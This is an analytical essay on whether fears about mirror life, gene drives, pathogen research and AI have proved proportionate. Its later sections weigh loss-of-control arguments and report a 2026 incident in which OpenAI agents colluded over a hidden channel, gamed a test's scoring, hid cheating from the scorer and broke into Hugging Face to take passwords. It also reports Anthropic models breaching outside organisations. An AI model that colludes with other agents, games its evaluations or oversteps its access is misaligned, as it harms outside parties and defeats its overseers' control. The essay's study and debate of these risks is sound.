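Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks the warning about mirror life has a 30 per cent chance of being right. An experiment with immune cells would show a strong response 70 per cent of the time if the warning is wrong, and 10 per cent if it is right. A strong response would lower the estimate to about 6 per cent, and a weak one would raise it to 56 per cent. No safe experiment can settle the last step, the spread through whole ecosystems, so a sizeable doubt would remain even after reassuring results at every other step.

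#### What scientific bodies have decided

UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board described the risks as "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to work out rules. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the board's finding that laboratories have already built several of the basic parts. The American ban of July 2026 includes, in a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms.

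In *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an opinion article in The Straits Times, scientists who helped host a meeting in Singapore that September acknowledge that many of the risks are extrapolations. No binding worldwide ban exists, and researchers have not agreed at what stage of work toward a mirror organism legal restrictions should begin. The techniques that would help researchers make one also produce useful drugs and basic knowledge about cells. In 2026 a team at Adamala's university assembled SpudCell from non-living chemicals. Its molecules have the ordinary handedness, and it can copy its genes and divide for a few generations. Adamala and colleagues had said in 2024 that most research on synthetic cells should continue.

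A rule against building a mirror organism easily passes the threshold test. Suppose the rule costs $10 billion in lost benefits and would halve the chance of a disaster that kills 80 million people, or 1 per cent of humanity. If we value each life at only $1 million, the rule is worth having as long as the chance of the disaster is more than 1 in 4,000. Gardiner's conditions also apply, since nobody can estimate the odds well and people would give up little. A rule that stopped all work on mirror molecules would cost far more and would need much better evidence.

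### Engineered wild species

Some biologists want to genetically alter wild animals and plants. The most disputed method is a gene drive, a piece of DNA that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit instead of the usual half, so that it can spread through a wild population. In October 2025 in Abu Dhabi, the governments and conservation groups that make up the International Union for Conservation of Nature adopted a policy of judging such projects case by case and narrowly rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. Doudna told Noema that releasing altered insects could have unintended effects on the environment. But malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, and a gene drive against the mosquitoes that carry it might save many of them. A drive that targets one species can be tested in cages before any release. If it fails, the harm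 may be local or may cross a continent, depending on the species and the design, so a single rule for every project would ignore the difference between a mouse on a remote island and a mosquito found in half of Africa.

### Where the five tests disagree

| Test | Embryo editing | Pathogen research | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of similar alarms | Mixed: fears about IVF babies proved mostly wrong, but some early gene therapies caused cancer | Strong for escapes, weak for pandemics from altered germs | No close match; the alarm of 1974 was mostly wrong, while warnings about invasive species were often right |
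| Response to facts | Good on safety, poor on inheritance as such | Good in principle, but nobody has collected the key figures | Good: the warners named what would change their minds |
| Source of the warning | Gene therapy specialists protecting their field | Scientists on both sides, some with careers or past claims at stake | Partly people who gave up their own goal |
| Route to harm | Faults observed in embryos | Escapes observed, wide spread of an altered germ conjectured | Middle steps inferred, first and last conjectured |
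| Severity against cost | Permanent for a family; waiting hurts few people | Possibly millions of deaths; lost benefits disputed | Possibly the worst of the three; almost no cost to refraining |
| Verdict | Proportionate concern about safety; a permanent ban needs a moral argument | Proportionate concern; the breadth of the 2026 ban is open to question | Proportionate concern, if rules spare mirror molecules |

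The tests could give a different result for embryo editing as the technique improves. Its route to harm is the best documented of the three today, but could also be the first to close if laboratories remove the faults. The objection to making inherited changes would then have to justify a ban on its own, and legislators who had relied on safety would need to decide whether they accept it.

Mirror life has the least direct evidence of harm but the strongest case for stopping, because so little would be lost by giving up the organism. If a cheap and badly needed medicine could come only from a mirror bacterium, the same uncertain evidence would justify much less restriction. Pathogen research falls between embryo editing and mirror life. The source test helps least there, because virologists who defend the experiments may lose their funding, and some of the officials who banned them had publicly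 blamed such work for a pandemic before they took office.

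## Fears about AI that events have begun to test

Several fears about AI came with a date or a number, and some of those dates have passed, so the predictions can be checked against events. Warnings about mirror bacteria can't be checked this way because nobody has made such bacteria. A fair assessment compares what somebody predicted, and by when, with the best evidence since. Predictions that AI would not or could not do something should be assessed the same way.

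### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages, but published only a much smaller version. The company worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. Critics accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and the full model in November.

By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published a model of the same size using about $50,000 of computing, so holding GPT-2 back could have delayed a determined propagandist only by months. The warning was wrong as a prediction about GPT-2.

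The broader fear that AI would make written deception cheap to produce came true several years later, with better models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models to write or translate posts. None had gained much of an audience by using them. By 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than 1,000 websites publishing mostly AI-written news with little human supervision.

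OpenAI's decision was more reasonable than the outcome suggests. The company could publish the model later but could never recall it, and a nine-month delay did little to hinder researchers. During the delay, OpenAI also learned from Cornell University researchers that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for a version half the size, so the final release added little danger.

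### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum, after surveying about 1,500 experts, ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because billions of people were about to vote. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a deepfake of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

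The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during the 2024 British, French and European Parliament elections, and no sign that any of them had changed a result. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined 78 political uses of AI worldwide. Half were not meant to deceive anyone, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 argument that people who spread disinformation have more trouble reaching an audience than making fakes.

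These counts miss messages that people pass on privately. None of these studies would detect a fake that swayed one voter in 1,000, although it could decide a close race. The evidence against the predicted flood of fakes is therefore stronger than the evidence against small effects.

Deepfakes did more damage outside politics. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fakes, and many women and girls have found fake sexual images of themselves online. Chatbots may also influence voters more than deepfakes do. In an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025, likely Trump voters who talked with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the measured effect of advertisements in earlier elections, but volunteers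 in an experiment are more attentive than most voters.

### Jobs for young workers

Predictions of job losses have a mixed history. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years.

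The best-known evidence on his side comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. In August 2025 they reported, using payroll records covering millions of American workers, that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs at the same firms. Older workers in the exposed occupations saw no such decline, and the losses were concentrated where AI replaces tasks instead of assisting with them. In later updates, the team found a larger gap.

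Other researchers found no such effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than 1 per cent. Their data ended in 2024, when the tools were weaker. Economists at Yale University and the Brookings Institution found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet spread, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT appeared.

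These results are compatible. Suppose that young people in the most exposed jobs make up 2 per cent of all workers, a figure chosen for illustration. A 13 per cent fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about a quarter of 1 per cent, which a study of the whole workforce could easily miss.

The cause is harder to establish because interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped recruiting. The Stanford team compared workers within the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of shocks that hit a whole firm equally. But a firm short of money may still cut junior programmers before junior accountants for reasons unrelated to AI. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so nobody can judge it yet.

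### AI help for novices in biology

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate committee that, on current trends, AI might within two or three years supply the knowledge that most people lack to carry out a large biological attack. Those two or three years ended between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

The research group Active Site ran the most direct test in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic code. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the other group (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did better on four of five tasks, though chance could explain each difference. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible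 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial had so few successes that its results are compatible with AI lowering the completion rate by about nine percentage points or raising it by about six, which would nearly double it. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it is weak evidence about the rare, persistent person whom biosecurity specialists worry about, and it provides no evidence about the models of late 2026.

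Written tests had suggested a larger danger than the laboratory trial did. In a trial that Anthropic ran in 2025, people using its Claude Opus 4 model wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people using only the internet. Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help novices. The laboratory trial suggests that the quality of a plan is a poor guide to what its author can do in a laboratory. It doesn't show that the safeguards were an overreaction, since Anthropic adopted them before anyone had the result.

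### Water and electricity

In 2023 Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 consumed half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length answers, or 10 to 50 millilitres each. News reports described this as a bottle of water per conversation. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.26 millilitres. The comparison is rough, because Google measured its own newer system and left out the water that power stations use, which Ren's team had counted.

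The fear that data centres would use too much water has not held up for the United States as a whole, though it has come true in some towns. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, roughly 3 per cent of what the country's golf courses use in a year. The power stations supplying them consumed about 12 times as much. But water comes from particular rivers and aquifers, so a small national total can still strain a local supply. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres were using more than a quarter of the city's supply by 2021.

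Electricity is a more serious problem, and both alarming and reassuring predictions about it have proved wrong. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in *Forbes* that computers and the internet would take half of America's electricity within a decade, and nothing close to that happened. Then, between 2010 and 2018, the world's data centres did about six times as much computing with only 6 per cent more electricity, and many people concluded that efficiency gains would keep offsetting the growth. But those gains stopped keeping pace, and American data centres' electricity use rose from 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 to 176 in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of the national total. The Berkeley laboratory expected it to reach between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours by 2028.

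Households have begun to pay for this. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern states, holds auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available. In 2024 the price rose from $29 to $270 per megawatt-day. The official who monitors PJM's market attributed 63 per cent of the auction's cost, or $9.3 billion, to data centres. Some of that demand was forecast, so customers were partly paying for data centres that companies may never finish.

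### Reassurances that failed

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text explains why an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By spring 2023, GPT-4 could answer such questions. LeCun's broader view, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, remains unsettled.

In January 2023, after ChatGPT scored a D on one of his exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would earn top marks on five out of six of them by 2029. Two months later GPT-4 earned an A. In November 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao said that a new set of very hard problems would probably resist AI for at least several years. In December 2026 the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, and two other US bodies wrote that the newest models had solved some of the most complex unsolved problems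 in mathematics.

In a 2023 paper, Grady and Castro, whose think tank is affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, described a panic cycle that implied fear of AI would subside as people became familiar with it. Pew Research Center surveys found that 52 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, and 50 per cent in 2025. AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar disaster rose over roughly the same period. The cycle has no timetable, so fear may still fade, but it has not yet subsided as Grady and Castro expected. Their advice to pause new rules depended partly on that expectation.

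### The tally

| Claim | Made in | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 would help people deceive on a large scale | 2019 | Failed for GPT-2; partly true of later models |
| Deepfakes would badly distort elections | 2024 | No measurable effect on results; serious harm through fraud and sexual images |
| AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs | 2025 | Too early; disputed signs of loss among the young |
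| AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks | 2023 | Not shown with mid-2025 models; unknown for newer ones |
| AI uses alarming amounts of water | 2023 | Exaggerated nationally; true in some places |
| Efficiency would hold down data centres' electricity use | 2010s | True until about 2018, then false |
| A model trained on text could never learn simple physical facts | 2022 | Failed in little more than a year |
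| Public fear of AI would subside | 2023 | Not so far |

Neither these eight hand-picked claims nor the Pessimists Archive can show how often fears about technology come true. The eight claims do suggest that people misjudge when and how a danger will appear more often than they invent one. The fears that failed most clearly predicted a sudden effect from one model or in one year. A missed date should therefore lower confidence in the forecaster's timing more than confidence that the danger exists. For example, the fear that AI agents would act outside their permissions was easy to mock until OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

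### The encryption warning of late 2026

In November 2026 a rumour spread that AI had broken the encryption protecting bank accounts and private messages. Much of that encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do some calculations much faster, could solve several of them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore published replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, which governments and companies are gradually adopting.

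CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic* traces the rumour to 15 November, when an Anthropic employee sent a 283-page paper to cryptographers who were about to meet at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper concerned the new standards, not the encryption in general use, and its main result would be of practical use only to someone with a quantum computer containing more atoms than the observable universe. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote ten days later that he was virtually certain the AI companies were holding back important discoveries. Outsiders put the paper and Aaronson's statement together and concluded that somebody had broken RSA, an older, widely used encryption system.

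| Date | Who | What they claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November | Posts on X, one of which Elon Musk amplified | An AI company had "cracked" RSA |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Unreleased models had found theoretical results with no practical effect on today's security |
| 2 December | The NSA, the White House cyber office and the US cybersecurity agency CISA | AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, with no "immediate and widespread threat" |
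| 2 December | Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle | Organisations should move to the new standards as soon as possible |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic | Their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption |

The eight companies' letter, often cited as proof of the danger, does not mention AI or any weakness. Its full text, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), is two sentences supporting the government's advice and offering to help. The government claimed that AI had found something new, and OpenAI and Anthropic made the same claim three days later. A US official told reporters that this was a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum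 Advances*.

Nobody has said publicly which algorithms are affected or how badly. The five tests have to work without that answer.

**The record of similar alarms.** Claims of a sudden break in a major encryption system have a poor record. In 2021 a respected German mathematician said his new method destroyed RSA, but it did not. In April 2024 a paper claimed a quantum method against the mathematics of the new standards, but other researchers found an error in eight days. Warnings that an ageing algorithm is weakening have been much more reliable. In 2005 cryptographers reported a theoretical flaw in SHA-1, a method of checking that nobody has altered a file, and in 2017 a team demonstrated a practical attack. The rumour about RSA resembles the claims of sudden breaks, while the official warning resembles the reports of gradual weakening, though AI could make the time from theoretical flaw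 to practical attack shorter than the 12 years it took for SHA-1.

**Response to facts.** The rumour shrank once people could read Anthropic's papers, and by 4 December Musk was saying there was no immediate risk. The official warning is harder to check because OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They have good reason to, but for now outsiders must rely on the people who have seen the evidence.

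The warning comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which profit from a reputation for powerful models. James Lyne, head of the security research firm SANS Institute, told CNN that he wished the laboratories had denied the rumours sooner, and security experts worry that such episodes teach people to ignore real warnings. However, both companies have committed to moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned, which would be an expensive step to take only for publicity.

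The most useful witness is Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who works for neither company. He called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). His information came from the NSA, so his assessment was not fully independent. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, which better encryption makes harder, so its advice runs partly against its own interest. But it has damaged trust in the past by promoting a standard that cryptographers suspected of containing a back door. The reassurance needs the same scrutiny as the warning, because the companies consulted the government on what to disclose, and both the companies and the government wanted to calm markets. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that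 Bitcoin plunged that week while the shares of cybersecurity firms soared.

**The route to harm.** The discovery of weaknesses has been observed, but only by insiders. The next step, turning a mathematical weakness into a practical way of reading protected data, is conjecture. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, rightly warns that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break a working system. However, she wrote two days before the companies confirmed their findings, and she based her conclusion that people are "largely fine" mostly on the harmless paper. It is inferred that hostile researchers could find the same weaknesses, because two American laboratories have each found some in recent months, and that many organisations would still be exposed, because they replace encryption slowly.

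**Severity and permanence against the cost of acting.** *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the agency's statement that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. Nobody can take back a copied medical record or diplomatic cable. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed that data is in danger if the time it must stay secret, plus the time needed to switch encryption, is longer than the time until somebody can break the current encryption. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs three years to switch depends on its present encryption holding for 23 years. For a password that changes daily, the encryption would need to hold for barely more than three years.

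Most organisations will have to switch anyway because of quantum computers, so heeding the warning adds only the cost of hurrying. The White House estimated in 2024 that switching federal agencies would cost $7.1 billion by 2035. If hurrying adds a fifth, or $1.4 billion, a successful attack would cost $100 billion, and moving early would prevent half of that loss, then hurrying is worthwhile when the chance of an attack exceeds 1.4 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or about 3 per cent. Only the $7.1 billion is a real estimate, but the threshold stays low unless the possible loss is fairly small.

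Replacing encryption too quickly can break working systems, and Richard Horne, the British centre's chief executive, advised most users to take a measured approach, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The replacement standards are also newer, and Anthropic's published papers slightly lowered the company's long-term confidence in the mathematics behind two of them. The cryptographers who reviewed those papers still recommended switching. They suggested combining methods based on different mathematics, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data, and building systems that can change algorithms quickly.

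On this evidence, the belief that AI had broken RSA was a technology panic, while the advice to move to new algorithms faster is a proportionate concern. That second judgement should change if outside cryptographers examine the weaknesses and find them trivial, or if someone turns them into a working method before most systems have moved. If neither happens, years without an attack won't show whether the warning was false or whether heeding it prevented harm. OpenAI and Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the details once the old algorithms are out of use.

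## The warning that humans could lose control of AI

People who warn about losing control of AI fear that a capable enough system could stop anyone from correcting a mistake in it. By contrast, engineers can replace a weak encryption algorithm even after somebody has broken it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, and by autumn several writers were calling the reaction a panic.

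### The argument in its strong and cautious forms

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the boldest version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, AI that outdoes humans at almost every mental task. Their argument has six steps.

1. Developers grow AI systems more than they design them. They adjust billions of numbers until the answers improve, and nobody can read a system's aims from those numbers.
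2. Rewarding good results does not reliably produce the intended aims. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet food because sugar supplies energy, yet their descendants invented sweeteners that supply almost none.
3. Companies keep improving their systems until one surpasses people at planning, science and persuasion.
4. That system gathers resources and resists being switched off, because both help with almost any aim.
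5. People fail to stop it.
6. It uses the planet for its own ends, and everyone dies.

In an interview with Albergotti (2025), *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Soares defended the last step by saying that "happy, healthy, flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem". Joseph Carlsmith's calculation covered similar steps and came to about 5 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares think death is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

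The International AI Safety Report is much more cautious. More than 100 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, published its second edition in February 2026. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They judged that existing systems could not yet cause this, but that the necessary abilities, such as working alone for long periods, were improving. Models were also getting better at telling a test from real use, which makes tests less reliable. The experts reported wide disagreement about how likely a loss of control is.

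Scott Aaronson, who read a draft of the book, holds a position between these two. In his preview, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he doubts that an AI's goals would be as independent of its abilities as the argument requires, and he suspects that practical obstacles would slow an AI that tried to build robot factories and self-copying machines. But he wants governments to be far more cautious. He thought the worry comically premature in 2008, and changed his mind after AI systems began lying in pursuit of a goal and cheating on their own evaluations, as Yudkowsky had predicted.

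Albergotti objects that there is no way to disprove the book's thesis. That is true of its last two steps, which nobody can test without building the dangerous system. The earlier steps can be tested, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have a stronger case if they said which results would make them less certain.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the main opposing argument in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word does not mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

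Their first argument is that AI methods, useful products based on them, and widespread adoption advance at different speeds, with adoption the slowest. Factories needed about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make organisations careful. The two writers therefore expect large economic effects over decades, which would give people time to respond.

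Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that people became powerful more through tools and institutions than through bigger brains, so an AI system should be compared with people who have AI systems of their own. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they expect a growing share of human work to be controlling AI with methods engineers already apply to other machines, such as restricted access, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

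"AI as Normal Technology" answers the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals by arguing that companies would not give a system an important task until it had done well at smaller ones. An AI that took instructions absurdly literally would fail at buying office supplies long before anyone let it run a factory. Deliberate deception is a harder case, which the paper treats as an engineering problem that researchers can study.

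"AI as Normal Technology" recommends that governments reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage from many kinds of failure. It argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A legal scholar notes in a Jotwell review that this argument is aimed only at overly aggressive safety laws, such as the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and not at laws on deepfakes or lost jobs.

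#### What they have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor answered common misreadings in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and are expanding their original essay into a book due in 2027. In November 2025 they wrote an essay in *Asterisk* with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Both groups agreed that AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, that nobody yet knows how to give AI reliable aims, and that AI should not control critical systems. They disagreed mainly about how soon such AI would arrive.

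In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview given before the July break-in, Narayanan called threats to humanity a valid worry and said he was glad people study them. He still expected the bottlenecks between better AI and large effects to take decades to clear.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its readership, but it doesn't show whether the argument is sound. Two other objections are stronger.

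Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and do not give probabilities. Someone could agree that AI will most likely develop as electricity did and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, which would be enough to justify many precautions.

Bottlenecks in adoption delay the benefits of AI, and harms such as unemployment, more reliably than they delay a loss of control. A hospital must adopt an AI system before it can benefit from one, but a system that escapes from a laboratory can do harm without anyone adopting it.

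### The 2026 break-ins

The fullest account of the July incident is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by OpenAI, the company responsible. According to this account, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another in May, in violation of their restrictions, and some gained access to the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not know what it meant.

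OpenAI then restarted a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents set up a new message board, searched other companies' systems for help, and took private data and passwords from Hugging Face. A security alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first unauthorised message, led OpenAI to stop them.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 records of what the agents did and reasoned. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises their findings:

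- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack.
- Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring system.
- Agents tried to hide their cheating from the scoring system but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.
- An unreleased model did most of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI product, accounted for roughly 5 per cent.

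Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but they had read outside descriptions of the test and concluded that cheating would disqualify them. OpenAI's version did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The test encouraged agents to persist. It had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them (22 per cent). Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents refused to take part and called the activity unethical. One hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to.

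METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they relied on records that OpenAI supplied, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the company's safeguards or check its own report.

Anthropic found similar events in its own tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents dating back to April. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

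### Hazard or poor security

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* treats July as a turning point, the first publicly known case in which AI agents designed and carried out such an attack by themselves. The newsletter's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, thought the company's original announcement was publicity first and an apology second, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*

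The opposing view is that OpenAI made ordinary mistakes. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* describes the incident as a failure of safeguards in a research set-up, not a sign that rogue agents are about to take over. The essay in the Breakthrough Journal makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught, and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets, with the protections it uses in its products switched off. It compares such tests to flying a prototype aircraft until something breaks.

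Much of this is right. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's protections could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. It also found that its existing monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face if it had been running.

But the comparison with aircraft is imperfect, because a crash during a test flight is not supposed to destroy other people's property. The essay also says that every prominent incident took place where developers were deliberately testing a model's limits. OpenAI, however, traced the unauthorised messages to training runs two months earlier. In September, after security had been tightened, the Press Trust of India reported that another agent in training had got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused work again.

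The two readings are compatible if we separate hazard from exposure. The incident showed a hazard, which is that some agents will attack outside systems when that seems useful for a task. Safeguards reduce the exposure, but even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. If it lowered the rate of such attempts from 1 in 100 tasks to 1 in 10,000, a company running a million similar tasks a day would still see 100 attempts a day.

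How much the July incident should change someone's estimate of the chance of a permanent loss of control depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose someone put the chance at 10 per cent, and thought an incident like this was 60 per cent likely by now if AI will prove very hard to control and 30 per cent likely if ordinary engineering will be enough. Their estimate should rise to about 18 per cent. Someone who thinks careless companies would have caused such an incident either way should not change their estimate.

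The table sets each step of the argument against the main reply and the evidence as of December 2026.

| Step | Narayanan and Kapoor's reply | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read a system's aims from its numbers | Control need not depend on reading them | Observed, though research is making progress |
| Training produces unintended aims | A fault that engineers can find and fix | Observed for cheating, conjectured for lasting aims |
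| AI surpasses people at most mental tasks | People with AI tools will keep up | Inferred from the trend |
| A system gathers resources and resists correction | Nobody will give power to a system without a good record | Gathering access observed, resisting shutdown conjectured |
| People fail to stop it | Monitoring and cut-offs will work | Conjectured; OpenAI stopped the July agents |
| Everyone dies | Resilience limits the damage | Conjectured |

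OpenAI could still end the test in the July incident, so it was not a loss of control as Bengio's experts use the term. But it is evidence about an intermediate step in the argument, because some agents stopped reasoning about their own task and collected passwords and access that might help the group later. The book predicts that capable systems will do this on a much larger scale.

### The charge of panic in autumn 2026

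The debate grew much louder in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Critics of the alarm made several arguments, some much better than others.

**AI as the new Covid.** Michael Lind, an American political writer, published *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026) in the online magazine UnHerd. He argues that existing laws, with modifications, can deal with any threat from AI. He sees AI as a set of tools with separate uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and defence, not as a single thing to regulate. He notes that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission and a critic of large technology companies, had both just said that current law applies.

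Khan did say so, but in the message Lind quotes she also wrote that governments can and must pursue new efforts alongside existing law. Existing law also has a gap. Hutchins pointed out that American hacking law punishes people who knowingly break into a system, and OpenAI had not meant its agents to attack Hugging Face. Courts could still award damages, but only after the harm, which is adequate for a stolen database but useless if nobody is left able to sue. Regulating by sector makes sense for a medical chatbot, but it does less about a general model that escapes during training, before it is used in any sector.

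In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, Bate writes that he used to think fears of new technology always faded. The Covid pandemic convinced him that governments choose extreme measures when they are uncertain, treat disagreement as immoral and rarely give up emergency powers. This is a good reason to demand that any restriction on AI include a condition for ending it.

The comparison with Covid doesn't show that the danger from AI is imaginary. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, so Covid was a severe threat even where the response was excessive. People who fear AI use the same analogy. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) reports from a Californian conference that an AI laboratory employee compared the present to December 2019, when something strange was happening elsewhere and nobody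 knew what to make of it. Neither side can use the analogy to establish whether AI is dangerous.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, a Prospect article, Philip Ball argues that AI companies have set the terms of the debate and cultivated a myth of geniuses whose creations are too powerful for anyone else to understand. He also points out that Coxon's and Hubinger's claims are not new. Ball writes that the real counter-argument is about framing, not probabilities.

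But Ball himself traces the warning to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, Stephen Hawking, Yudkowsky and Soares, none of whom was selling AI. Aaronson suggests that Yudkowsky's warnings drew investors' attention to advanced AI and helped lead to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. If so, the warnings may have sped up the development of advanced AI. Also, someone who sets probabilities aside, as Ball does, has no way to learn from an event like the July break-in.

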